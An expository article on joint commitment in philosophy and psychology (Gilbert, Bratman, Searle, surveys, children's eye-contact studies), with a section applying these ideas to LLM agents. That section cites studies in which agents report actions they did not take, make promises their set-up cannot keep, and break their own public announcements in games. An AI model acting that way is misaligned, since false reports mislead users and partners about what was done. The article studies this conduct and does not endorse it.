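# Can AI agents form joint commitments, and does cooperation require them?

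## What a joint commitment is

A joint commitment binds two or more people to do something together, and each owes it to the others to do their part. Two people who agree to carry a table upstairs have made one. If one of them puts down their end halfway up and walks off, the other is entitled to complain and to expect an explanation. A neighbour who is watching may find this odd but has no such entitlement, because the person who left owed the neighbour nothing. Philosophers have tried since the late 1980s to explain what entitles the partner to complain. Psychologists have looked for signs of joint commitment in young children and apes, and AI researchers now test software agents that work in pairs and teams.

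Acting side by side, coordinating and cooperating can all be looser relations than this. Two strangers who each carry a chair up the same stairs act side by side, and if one goes home, the other's chair still gets upstairs. If they keep to opposite walls to avoid colliding, they coordinate, because each adjusts to the other's movements for reasons of their own. Cooperation goes further, since it means acting to benefit others or reach a common aim when one could do otherwise. A neighbour who hears the table coming and clears some boxes off the landing cooperates with the carriers, but they would have had no grounds for complaint if the neighbour had stayed indoors. Each carrier does have grounds for complaint if the other leaves, because they said "Shall we?" and "Yes".

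People acting together can look the same as people acting side by side. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1990 with an example that Ludwig (2007) quotes in full in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People are sitting in different parts of a park when it starts to rain, and they all get up and run to a shelter in the middle. Each runs for their own sake, whatever the others do. Now suppose the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreography calls for everyone to converge on that spot. The dancers may move in exactly the same way as the people running from the rain, but only the dancers are doing something together.

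Searle located the difference in what the runners intend. A picnicker's intention is "I am running to the shelter", while a dancer's depends on a further intention about what "we" are doing. Ordinary grammar doesn't mark this difference. In Ludwig's example, "We intend to sing the national anthem" can mean that each of us separately plans to sing it, or that we plan to sing it jointly. Shared intention is whatever makes the joint reading true.

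An intention about "us" does not by itself bind people to each other, because on Searle's view one person can have it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a helper who leans on a stalled car, thinking "we are pushing the car", while the person beside them is only stretching their calves before a run. The helper has the intention, but the runner owes the helper nothing.

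### Decisions, promises and joint commitments

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has put joint commitment at the centre of her account of social life since 1989. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, describes a simpler case with only one person. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then scolds herself. Her decision, even if she made it on a whim, makes walking the other way a mistake. But the decision is a personal intention, which she formed by herself and can drop by herself, just by changing her mind.

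Someone who makes a promise voluntarily takes on an obligation to a particular person. If Sophia promises a friend a lift home, she owes the lift to that friend, whereas she owes it to everyone not to harm them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that the person who receives a promise gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will in that one matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008). The friend can insist on the lift or release Sophia from the promise, but Sophia can't release herself.

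In a joint commitment, each party has authority over the others, because they all made the commitment. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's," each has openly shown readiness to commit, and each knows that the other has. On Gilbert's account, that is enough to commit them jointly. Neither can then cancel the arrangement alone, unless they had a special understanding that allowed it.

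Bob and Lily now have directed obligations to each other. A directed obligation is owed to a particular person, who may demand performance or waive it. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he walk on and to rebuke him for stopping, but it is far from obvious that a passer-by could do either. Gilbert treats "José owes Marta his continuing to walk" and "Marta has the standing to demand it" as two ways of stating one fact. Standing is an entitlement that Marta may not always be right to use. She might do better to ask José first whether something is wrong.

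Philosophers dispute much of this account, especially the rule that a party can't leave on their own. Gilbert's main rival, Michael Bratman, explains acting together through the interlocking plans of individuals. Philosophers also disagree about how to separate promises from joint commitments, and some think a promise is itself a kind of joint commitment. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a joint commitment binds every party, while a promise can bind only one.

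People can also feel bound when nobody has agreed to anything. Gilbert imagines someone who has regularly brought food to a homeless person on a nearby corner without promising, or even deciding, to continue. That person may feel that they can't just stop, and perhaps morally they shouldn't. Psychologists call the felt pressure to do one's part a sense of commitment. It can exist without a joint commitment, which makes it difficult to detect joint commitments from behaviour.

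### How an LLM agent runs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text that produces new text in response to its input. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as write. Software gives the model its instructions, the messages so far and a description of the available tools, such as a calendar or a file editor. The model then produces either an ordinary message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. When the model produces a message with no tool request, control returns to the user. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls everything between the user's message and that return a turn.

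An AI agent does not run between turns. After writing "I'll remind you tomorrow", it will run again only when someone writes to it, unless its operators have given it a scheduler. Its memory also depends on the set-up. Within one conversation, the software can feed the earlier messages back in, but across conversations the agent has only what a memory tool has stored.

Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment when nothing in the agent's set-up could carry it out. They gave several models 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four smaller open-weight models made empty promises or reported actions they had not taken in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger OpenAI model, did so in 4.4%, and mostly declined or asked a question instead. Even when they had the right tool, all the models,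 including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised without using it. A person who agrees to carry a table tomorrow may break their word, but they will still be around to do it, whereas an agent may not be running then.

In that study's definition of commitment, which comes from older work on software agents, a debtor owes a creditor an action once some condition holds and within some period, unless released. This has the structure of a promise and doesn't make the two parties jointly committed to anything.

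Two agents can reach each other only through channels that the software provides. In the simplest arrangement, the software inserts one agent's message into the other's input, much as if a user had typed it. Agents can also read and write the same files, and then they may affect each other without exchanging messages. In the experiments of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the instructions described a store of notes as a convenience for the agent itself, and nobody told the agents that any other agent existed. When an agent saw a list that included another agent's entry, it went on to read an entry by another agent in 213 of 215 cases, and in 280 of 286 cases in a second implementation. Pairs succeeded at the joint task only through that store. The agents coordinated without having been told of each other, whereas Searle's picnickers knew that there were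 other people in the park. The results do not establish that any agent intended to coordinate.

### Two games, and what talk is worth

Whether cooperation needs commitment depends partly on what makes cooperation difficult. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this difficulty.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the prisoner's dilemma (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs below are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). Higher numbers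 are better, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who both see this get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

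The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3. Stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters, so a hunter who thinks the odds are even should hunt hare. Carrying the table upstairs is a stag hunt if both people want it upstairs more than they want to avoid the effort.

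A commitment would play a different role in each game. Stag hunters lack only assurance. A joint commitment could provide it, but so could anything else that raises *p* above three quarters. David Hume wrote of two men who row a boat together "tho' they have never given promises to each other", and Skyrms reads their situation as a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance alone doesn't help, because a prisoner who is certain that the other will stay silent still does better by confessing. A commitment helps there only if the players give it weight against their own payoffs, or if breaking it leaves them worse off later, as it can when the same players meet repeatedly.

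The players might also talk first. Their talk is called "cheap talk" if sending a message does not itself change anyone's payoff and leaves the sender free to act differently. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) argues that such talk can still be informative. In its example, a job applicant tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

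The same test distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter set on hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag". If hares were easier to catch when the other person hunted stag, the announcement would not be credible, because a hare hunter would make it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, every player wants the other to stay silent, including a player who is about to confess, so the listener learns nothing from "I won't talk".

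In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The same model could also keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. It is hard to see how two agents could have a joint commitment if only one of them treats "I will" as binding.

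### Two questions and five steps

Whether AI agents can form joint commitments is a separate question from whether cooperation requires them. Hume's rowers seem to cooperate without a joint commitment, but Gilbert could reply that a joint commitment doesn't require an agreement, and that perhaps the rowers show their readiness to commit by rowing. People can also be jointly committed while barely cooperating. Marta and José might agree to walk to the bank while Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. For Gilbert, reaching the bank is still their collective goal. So AI agents might work well together without a joint commitment, and even if they could form one, they might still fail at the task.

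Joint commitment is easier to study in steps, and the carriers illustrate each one. They form the commitment when one asks and the other agrees. They then do their parts, which gets harder when their arms ache or a friend offers one of them something better to do. If the doorbell interrupts them, they resume, or one tries to bring the other back, which psychologists call re-engagement. If one defects, the other may protest, and the defector may attempt repair by apologising or coming back to finish. A carrier who wants to stop can ask the other for release.

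At each step an experimenter can look for a marker, an observable behaviour that is evidence of joint commitment but not proof of it. Marta may have full standing to rebuke José and still say nothing. When one of two people carrying a table walks away, the other may shout from pain rather than because a commitment was broken. Markers are even harder to interpret in LLM agents, since a model trained on human writing can produce an apology or a protest simply because people write such things in such situations.

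Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found a gap of this kind between behaviour and what produces it. They gave agents different risk preferences and paired them in a repeated joint decision task that people had done in an earlier experiment. The agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people do, so an experimenter who recorded only this convergence would have found the two groups much alike. But the agents showed little sign of adjusting to each other reciprocally, they tended to give more weight to rewards, and how they assigned responsibility for the results had no bearing on how far they compromised.

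## What binds the partners: Gilbert, Bratman and their critics

Philosophers disagree about what a joint commitment consists of, and whether a protest or an apology is evidence of one depends on the answer. Gilbert holds that people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts simply because they are acting together. Others explain acting together by what each person intends and plans, and attribute the obligations to ordinary morality.

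### Gilbert's walkers

Gilbert's best-known example is two people walking together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jack walks so fast that Sue can't keep up, and she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that Jack had an obligation to notice that Sue was falling behind and do something about it, and that Sue has the same obligation to him. Strangers on the same path have no such obligation to each other, so it must come from whatever makes this a walk together.

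On Gilbert's account, it comes from a joint commitment, which the walkers form as Bob and Lily did, by openly expressing readiness. They don't need words, and falling into step after a nod may be enough. But what they express must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. People can also express readiness to let one person in the group decide for them, as a walking club's members might with their leader.

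The partners are then committed to pursue a goal "as a body", so that their separate actions add up to what a single person with that goal would do. If the goal is to give the spare room one coat of paint and one partner has just painted a wall, the other shouldn't paint it again. Each now ought to do their part, though Gilbert does not mean that they morally ought to. No longer wanting to is too weak a reason to stop.

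Gilbert needs a further step to show that Jack and Sue owe it to each other to walk as they ought. She borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that someone with the standing to demand an action demands it as in some sense their own. Sue helped determine how both of them ought to walk, so when Jack ignores this, she can call him to order as a co-author of the arrangement, which a passer-by cannot do.

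*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* is Gilbert's reply to a rival design for cooperative creatures. In it, a customer named Dee worries that jointly committed creatures would live in fear of each other's rebukes. The salesman answers that they need not rebuke each other. If one creature falls behind and helping it is the most efficient way to reach the goal, the others will help, and they also owe each other that help.

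Neither partner can cancel the commitment alone, so Jack breaks it if he turns back without Sue's agreement, even if he has a very good reason and is right to turn back. Partners can set looser terms at the start. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both. Patty can say "I'm stopping here" and stop. She would need Fred's agreement for something more ambitious, such as staying with him all the way to Central Park.

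Several philosophers have accused this account of circularity. Jack and Sue become jointly committed by expressing readiness to each other, but that exchange itself looks like something they do together. If acting together requires an existing joint commitment, people could never form their first one. A defender could answer that each expresses a personal readiness, and that two people who are paying attention can both know this without any earlier joint action. This answer is incomplete because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyone can be ready to do something without anyone having committed to it. Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic, not as built from simpler parts, so the case for it rests on how much it explains, and above all on whether anything else could explain what Jack owes Sue.

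### Bratman's planners

Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, replies that the everyday idea of acting together has two sides: what acting together is, and what people who do it normally owe each other. In his view, Gilbert builds these obligations into the activity itself. Bratman starts instead from the intentions one person uses to organise a week or a career. His lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* argues that creatures who can plan this way need only certain further elements to act together.

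Partners do need some bond, because coordination alone is not enough to make an activity shared. Bratman (2008) points out that he and a stranger can avoid bumping into each other, and both know they are doing so, without acting together.

Suppose that two people share an intention to paint a house. Bratman's conditions, which Ludwig discusses in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, come to this:

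1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house. Intending to paint one's own half is not enough.
2. Each intends that they do it by way of both their intentions, and so acts partly because of what the other intends. Bratman calls this interlocking. A painter who plans to trick the other into doing the work fails the condition.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans (their "subplans") mesh. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they do not yet share an intention.
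4. Each intends that they respond to each other's plans and actions as they go.
5. Each believes that they will succeed in this way if both intentions last.
6. Each person's intention lasts only if the other's does.
7. They have common knowledge of all this.

Meeting Bratman's conditions gives the two painters a shared intention. To act together, they must also carry it out by responding to each other, so that if one is slow with the ladder, the other starts on the window frames. They can have different reasons for taking part, just as legislators from rival parties can pass a law together while finding each other's motives unacceptable. Bratman presents the conditions as sufficient, which leaves open that people might share an intention in some other way. Ludwig objects that the conditions describe one kind of joint activity and include features that shared intention in general does not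 need.

The list does not include obligation. Bratman agrees that people who share an intention usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are familiar moral ones. If one painter has led the other to count on her, she should not let the other down, and the same is true of anyone else whose expectations she has deliberately raised. Such duties can help keep the plan stable by giving each painter a reason not to drop the intention. Gilbert doubts that they are enough, and argues that shared plans are unstable without a joint commitment.

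The philosopher David Velleman raised a problem for the first condition. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, so I can intend only what I take to be up to me. If one painter can settle that both will paint, the other has no say, and they are hardly acting together. But if neither can settle it, neither can intend that both will paint.

Velleman's own solution gives each painter a conditional intention, "I will if you will". But Velleman saw that two such intentions are consistent both with both people painting and with both staying at home. Bratman relies on prediction instead. A painter can intend that both will paint if she can reasonably expect the other to join in, just as someone who can't control the weather can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if they can reasonably expect sun. Critics wonder whether people who are really acting together treat each other like the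 weather. But predicting an action does not make it less free, and people who know each other well predict each other all the time.

Others suggest that each partner intends only their own part, but Gilbert's example of two people walking together shows the problem with this. If Jack's part is to walk at a certain pace, he can do it while tripping Sue. If his part is "his share of our walk", the explanation already assumes the idea of doing something together. Gilbert has rejected the conditional reading of her own view that Velleman and others proposed. On her account, the partners settle the matter jointly, so neither has to settle it for the other. This avoids Velleman's problem only if two expressions of readiness can form one decision, a step that the circularity charge showed to be unexplained.

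### Searle, Tuomela and Tomasello

*Joint Guidance*, a paper on how people control what they do together, sorts these accounts by where they put the "we". Bratman puts it in the content of an ordinary intention, as when I intend that *we* paint. Gilbert puts it in the subject, because the partners intend as a body. Searle and Raimo Tuomela put it in the mode of intending, so intending something as one of us is a different attitude from intending it as an individual.

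Searle arrived at this view by attacking a 1988 proposal by Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. They had suggested that to have a "we-intention", a member of a group needs only to intend to do their part, to believe that the conditions for success hold, and to believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagined a class of business school graduates who have read Adam Smith and who each set out to get rich, convinced that the invisible hand will turn everyone's selfishness to the benefit of humanity. They all meet the conditions, but they are not acting together. Searle thought that any repair would presuppose the idea of cooperating, and concluded that we-intentions can't be broken down into anything simpler.

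On Searle's account, one person can have a we-intention alone, as the example of the helper at the stalled car illustrated. Bratman objects that this leaves out the practical connections between the partners, and Gilbert would agree. Tuomela's later theory requires more than Searle's. People act in what he calls the "we-mode" only if they share a group reason, so that each acts because of what the action does for the group. That seems too strict for the rival legislators, who pass a law together without agreeing on why.

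The psychologist Michael Tomasello studies shared intentionality, his term for the capacity to form joint goals and joint attention with others. In 2016 he drew on Gilbert's idea to argue that the emergence of joint commitment was a decisive step towards human morality. On his account, partners who make a joint commitment also agree to sanction whichever of them breaks it. A partner who protests therefore speaks for both, including the one at fault, and this gives rise to obligation.

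Gilbert replied in 2018 that people can understand a joint commitment without any moral understanding. They may grasp only that they should use their standing to rebuke when a rebuke is likely to help. She also recalls that Tomasello gave a workshop paper around 2000 called "Can two apes walk together?" and answered no. Their disagreement about morality affects how to read experiments on children. If Gilbert is right, a three-year-old who objects when a partner leaves the game might understand that they were jointly committed and still have no idea of fairness or desert. Tomasello sees the objection as an early form of morality.

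### Thieves, captives and saboteurs

Gilbert's separation of joint commitment from morality is hardest to defend when the partners are doing something immoral. Bratman imagines a pillager and a plunderer raiding a village together, with the plunderer slacking off in his search for loot. Bratman says that the pillager has no right to insist that the plunderer do his share, because nobody can have an obligation to plunder, yet the two are plainly acting together. If so, people can act together without being obligated to each other to do their parts. Gilbert answers that the plunderer does owe the pillager his part, but not morally. In her view, the pillager has the standing to demand it, even though morality forbids him to make the demand and forbids the plunderer to comply.

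This is consistent, but it makes the obligation rather insubstantial, since the person who has it should ignore it. *Two kinds of failure in joint action* offers a third possibility by distinguishing failing to do one's part from failing to respect one's collaborators. The plunderer could then wrong the pillager by leaving without a word, even if neither had an obligation to the other to loot. That would explain why thieves seem able to let each other down, without positing a special kind of obligation.

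Coerced partners are a harder case for Gilbert. Bratman offers them as another example of people who share an intention without owing each other anything. Gilbert, by contrast, accepts that someone forced into a joint activity is obligated even to the person who forced them. If a kidnapper forced a captive to help row a boat, the kidnapper would then have standing to rebuke the captive for rowing too slowly. Gilbert can add that the kidnapper would never be justified in using that standing and that the captive may escape at the first chance. But most people think that a promise extracted at gunpoint does not bind, and it is hard to see why a coerced joint commitment would.

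Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, tried to show that shared intention and joint commitment can each exist without the other. In their first example, a government at war asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is secretly a conscientious objector. They all agree to build it together, but then they lose equipment and mix the concrete wrongly, and the bridge is never finished. On Gilbert's account they have a joint commitment, but it would be odd to say that they share an intention to build a bridge. Gilbert could reply that they were never truly ready to commit. Kopec and Miller then change the example so that the volunteers are sincere at first and turn against the war later. In this version, the joint commitment remains after the shared intention is gone.

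They seem to be right about shared intention. Bratman makes the same point about Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to stop. He argues that, whatever they owe each other, their intentions explain why the walk will fail. But this does less to undermine the idea that agreements bind people. A volunteer who found out that the others were cheating would be in no position to complain, but only because he was cheating too.

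In the second story, a shop manager tells two strangers that they will each get a $500 gift certificate if they can bring four sundae ingredients to a checkout within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can speak, so each sprints to the nearer side, glancing back to see that the other is doing the same, and together they succeed. Yet Kopec and Miller think that if one had gone off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, because the one who left had never agreed to anything. They suggest that anyone who disagrees may be thinking of a general duty to help when helping takes almost no effort. To test this, they replace the prize with congratulations over the loudspeaker.

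Gilbert could reply that the backward glance is how each runner openly expresses readiness. A runner who left before the glance would then owe nothing, but one who left after it would owe an explanation. People's intuitions may differ on whether a glance is enough to create that obligation, and philosophers have started to ask other people about theirs.

### Survey experiments

Ordinary people's views matter more for Gilbert's theory than for most philosophers' theories. She holds that partners themselves understand that they have these obligations, and that they have them because they share an intention. Michael and Butterfill (2022) point out in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* that if ordinary people don't make that connection, her theory as she states it is in trouble.

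In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), Gomez-Lavin and Rachar ran six online surveys, each with 101 to 171 American adults. Participants read short stories and gave ratings from 0 to 6. In one story, Will's car has broken down. Some people read that Alexander walks past, others that he pushes the car for a few seconds, and others that he says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. The median rating of Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving was 0 when he walked past, 4 when he pushed briefly and 3.5 when he pushed for longer. Ratings of whether he had to help did not differ between the versions. Joining in seemed to give Alexander a duty he did not have before.

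People were less sure about rebukes. Their ratings of whether Will could call out "Hey, where are you going?" did not differ reliably overall across the three versions, perhaps because it is ungrateful to shout at someone who has stopped to help. A follow-up scenario had two walkers on equal terms, one of whom leaves. The median rating of the other's right to call out rose only from 0 for people who happened to be side by side to 1 for a pair who had met and chatted. People also inferred joint action from a demand. When one man leaving a lift told another "Come on, hurry up!", readers rated the two as acting together much more than when they simply walked out.

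Gilbert's rule that a partner needs permission to leave did worse. In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar 2021), 214 people read about two walkers on Fifth Avenue and rated whether the one who left had to ask permission. The median rating was 0 both for people walking side by side and for a pair who chatted, 1 for a pair who also laughed and kept pace, and 3 for a pair who had promised to walk to 55th Street. In a second survey, 192 people read about the chatting pair, and the median was 5 for a duty to give notice but only 1 for a duty to ask permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together creates a duty to give notice, and that a duty to ask permission comes from promising.

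The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the question about notice asked what the walker "should" do, while the one about permission asked what the walker "has to" do, and people should do many things that they don't have to do. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, put the permission question to 101 new people, this time using "should". The median ratings were 0.15 for the chatting pair and 4 for the pair who had promised, neither significantly different from the earlier result. The researchers compared two samples recruited at different times and from different websites, but nothing in the results suggests that the wording caused the low ratings.

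The survey's story is a bigger problem than its wording. Two people who bump into each other on Fifth Avenue and chat are very like Patty and Fred, and Gilbert says that Patty may stop whenever she wants. The promise also gave the walkers a destination, so we can't tell from the survey whether people thought permission was needed because of the promise or because the pair had agreed how far to go. In a fairer test, two people would agree to walk to the bank, without promising, and one of them would turn back.

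Bratman has to explain the duty to give notice. He said of such a walk only that neither person needs the other's permission to leave, and the survey results support him on that. But Rachar (2021), in *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention*, argues that this duty is awkward for any theory that builds shared intention out of individual ones. If one walker can end the shared intention by changing their mind, it is not obvious why they would owe the other a warning. Bratman could appeal to ordinary duties not to mislead people who are counting on us or, as Löhr suggested on his behalf, to politeness. We can't tell from survey participants' ratings of a duty to give notice which of these they had in mind.

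Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, also tested whether people see obligations between partners in an immoral project. Their 326 participants read about pairs at a cash machine. When two people were breaking into it together and the one with the bag walked out, the median rating of his duty to give notice was 5, against 0 for two people separately grabbing notes from a faulty machine. When a pair were working together to return the notes to the bank, the median was only 2, not significantly above the 1 for people returning them separately. Participants therefore saw more obligation between thieves than between honest partners, which counts against Bratman's claim that immoral projects create none. But they may have assumed that the thieves had planned their crime while the honest pair were improvising, or they may simply have thought it worse to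 be left behind at a break-in. The median rating for needing permission to leave was 2 for the thieves and 0 for the separate grabbers, although the thieves had promised nothing. This gives Gilbert some support in a case with a definite goal.

Michael and Butterfill tested one of Gilbert's own stories. Ned and Olive have planned to hike to the top of a hill, and on the way Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Gilbert thinks her statement is true even if both have secretly decided to stop halfway, but the 92 people in the first experiment did not agree. On a five-point scale, their average agreement with the statement was 4.56 when nobody had changed their mind and 2.43 when both had. Agreement that the two had a commitment fell from 4.08 to 2.43. In a second experiment with 91 people, changing Olive's words to "We will walk to the top of the hill" made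 little difference. Another experiment asked 63 people about a five-set tennis match. Agreement that the pair were still playing five sets hardly changed, but ratings of their commitment fell.

These results count against Gilbert's view that a shared intention survives when nobody intends to carry it out. They don't show that one partner can end a shared intention alone, because in every story both had changed their minds. Ratings of obligation did not differ between the versions in any of the three experiments, perhaps because "obligation" is a strong word to use about a hike.

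### Which markers each account predicts

Most of the behaviour that psychologists record in joint activities would fit more than one account. Gilbert and Bratman both expect partners to persist, to help each other and to try to bring back someone who stops. Their predictions differ mainly when a partner leaves, and most clearly when that partner gives fair warning and nobody has relied on them. Gilbert, unlike Bratman, would still expect the remaining partner to feel wronged unless they had agreed to the exit. The entries below show what each account implies for a sincere pair with an agreed goal.

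| Marker | Gilbert | Bratman | Searle and Tuomela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going when something better turns up | Yes, because a change of inclination is no reason to stop | Yes, while both intentions last | Searle: while the we-intention lasts. Tuomela: while the group's reason holds |
| Helps a partner who is struggling | Yes, and owes it | Yes, as a way to reach the goal | Likely, but not owed |
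| Tries to re-engage a partner who stops | Yes, and may demand it | Yes, as a way to reach the goal | Likely, but without standing to demand it |
| Protests as someone wronged | Has standing to, even among thieves, but may hold back | Only if the partner broke a moral duty, such as one created by reliance | No prediction |
| Gives notice before leaving | Yes, but notice alone is not enough | Usually, where the partner is counting on them | No prediction |
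| Asks to be released | Yes, unless the partners agreed on free exit | Only after a promise or something like it | No prediction |
| Apologises or makes amends after leaving | Yes, if the partner had not agreed | Only if leaving broke a moral duty | No prediction |

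## How a joint commitment is formed

Before two people are committed to carrying a table together, one has to propose it, the other has to accept, and both have to know that this has happened. If the first person doesn't hear the "yes", they may go to look for someone else while the second waits for them. The exchange can take a second and can happen without words.

### Proposal, acceptance and shared knowledge

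Accepting a proposal doesn't guarantee that both parties have the same plan in mind. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes one software agent telling another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM. The other replies "Confirmed", but the two have wrongly assumed that they share a time zone.

İnan and colleagues draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied how people in conversation make sure they have understood each other well enough for what they are doing. How much understanding is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, and people leave a lot unsaid when they can easily correct a misunderstanding. İnan and colleagues recommend a design in which agents propose, acknowledge, commit and repair misunderstandings as they go. The agents would also keep a shared record, separate from their private notes, and add an item only after one agent had proposed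 it and the other had accepted it. The paper does not test this design.

The common knowledge that Gilbert and Bratman require is demanding if taken literally, because nobody thinks through more than a few steps of "I know that you know". Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018), in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, suggest that communication is a shortcut. If one carrier catches the other's eye and nods at the table, both can see that they are attending to the same thing and to each other.

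Philosophers disagree about whether such a signal can bind anyone. Hume, John Rawls and Searle treated promising as a social convention, so only recognised words or gestures create the obligation. A nod might qualify, but a meaningful look probably wouldn't. T. M. Scanlon argues that people who deliberately lead someone to expect them to do something, knowing that the person wants to be sure of it, ought to do it. Neil MacCormick bases the obligation on having induced the other person to rely on them. Gilbert requires only that both people openly express readiness to commit. On the last three views, a look can be enough if the situation leaves little doubt about its meaning.

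### What children make of a look

Siposova and colleagues tested this with two versions of the stag hunt. Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello had earlier found that more four-year-olds cooperated when their partner smiled and looked back and forth between the big prize and the child's eyes than when she looked only at the prize. But it was unclear whether the eye contact, the smile or the attempt to communicate made the difference.

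In the first new study, 72 five-year-olds played with a puppet. Each player had one marble and could roll it towards either a white box with a small prize or a colourful box with a better one. The colourful box was too heavy for one marble to knock down. A small screen partly blocked the puppet's view of the colourful box, so the child couldn't be sure that the puppet knew it was there. Players weren't allowed to talk, and the researchers excluded 13 other children who broke this rule by telling their partner what they were going to do.

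The experimenter who worked the puppet put her face beside it. She made eye contact with half the children, with wide eyes and raised eyebrows, and passed a neutral gaze across the eyes of the other half. After the communicative look, 28 of 36 children (78%) went for the shared prize, compared with 17 of 36 (47%) after the neutral one.

The puppet always went for the small prize. Among children who had tried to cooperate, those who had received the communicative look fidgeted or looked disappointed more often, showing an average of 3.75 such signs compared with 1.65 for those who had not. Yet only one child in each group said that the puppet had done something wrong. The look made children expect cooperation, but there was little sign that they thought the puppet owed it to them. Siposova and colleagues suggest that the children took the look to mean "I can see it", which is not a promise.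 One boy, however, objected, "But you said", and then imitated the look.

The second study removed the screen, so the only uncertainty was what the partner would do. This time a child of six or seven played with an adult. They first looked at each other through a tube, and the adult's look was either communicative or neutral. Each then chose between sitting on a "beach" for a small prize and jumping into a "lake" for a better one, which they could win only if both jumped. The adult always stayed on the beach. The researchers analysed the 72 children who had jumped, and counted a protest only if the child both said that the adult had done wrong and mentioned something she had communicated, as in "You should do what you said!" After the communicative look 47% of the children protested, compared with 17% after the neutral look. In both groups 75% said that they had expected her to jump, so expectation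 alone does not explain the difference.

Part of the difference in protests may come from how the researchers counted them. A child who had received only a blank look had less communication to mention, but could have felt just as wronged. The training matters too, because in practice rounds the adult had looked through the same tube and said aloud where they should both go. In some of those rounds she then broke her word, and the child was supposed to correct her. A defender of the conventional view could say that this taught the children a small convention, that looking through the tube was the moment to make a proposal. But both groups had the same training, so it can't explain why raised eyebrows led to more protests than a blank look. The results support the modest conclusion that a look can replace a spoken proposal when both partners know that one is due.

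Of the 34 children in the communicative group whose reactions the researchers could score, 16 answered the look by raising their own eyebrows or nodding. Eleven of those 16 later protested, compared with 6 of the 18 who did not answer. We would expect this if acceptance turns one person's signal into a joint commitment. But with so few children, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), and children who answer an adult's look may also be more willing to protest to her.

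Babies can communicate with their eyes long before this. Salter and Carpenter found in *The Developmental Origins of Joint Attention* that some try to share attention through such looks by six months. *A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding* dates joint goals, which are part of joint commitments, to about 18 months, or 14 months in some circumstances. Siposova and colleagues put a basic understanding of the obligations that joint commitments create at about age three. If these ages are right, children can invite someone to join in for a year or more before they understand that accepting creates an obligation.

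### How apes begin and end a joint activity

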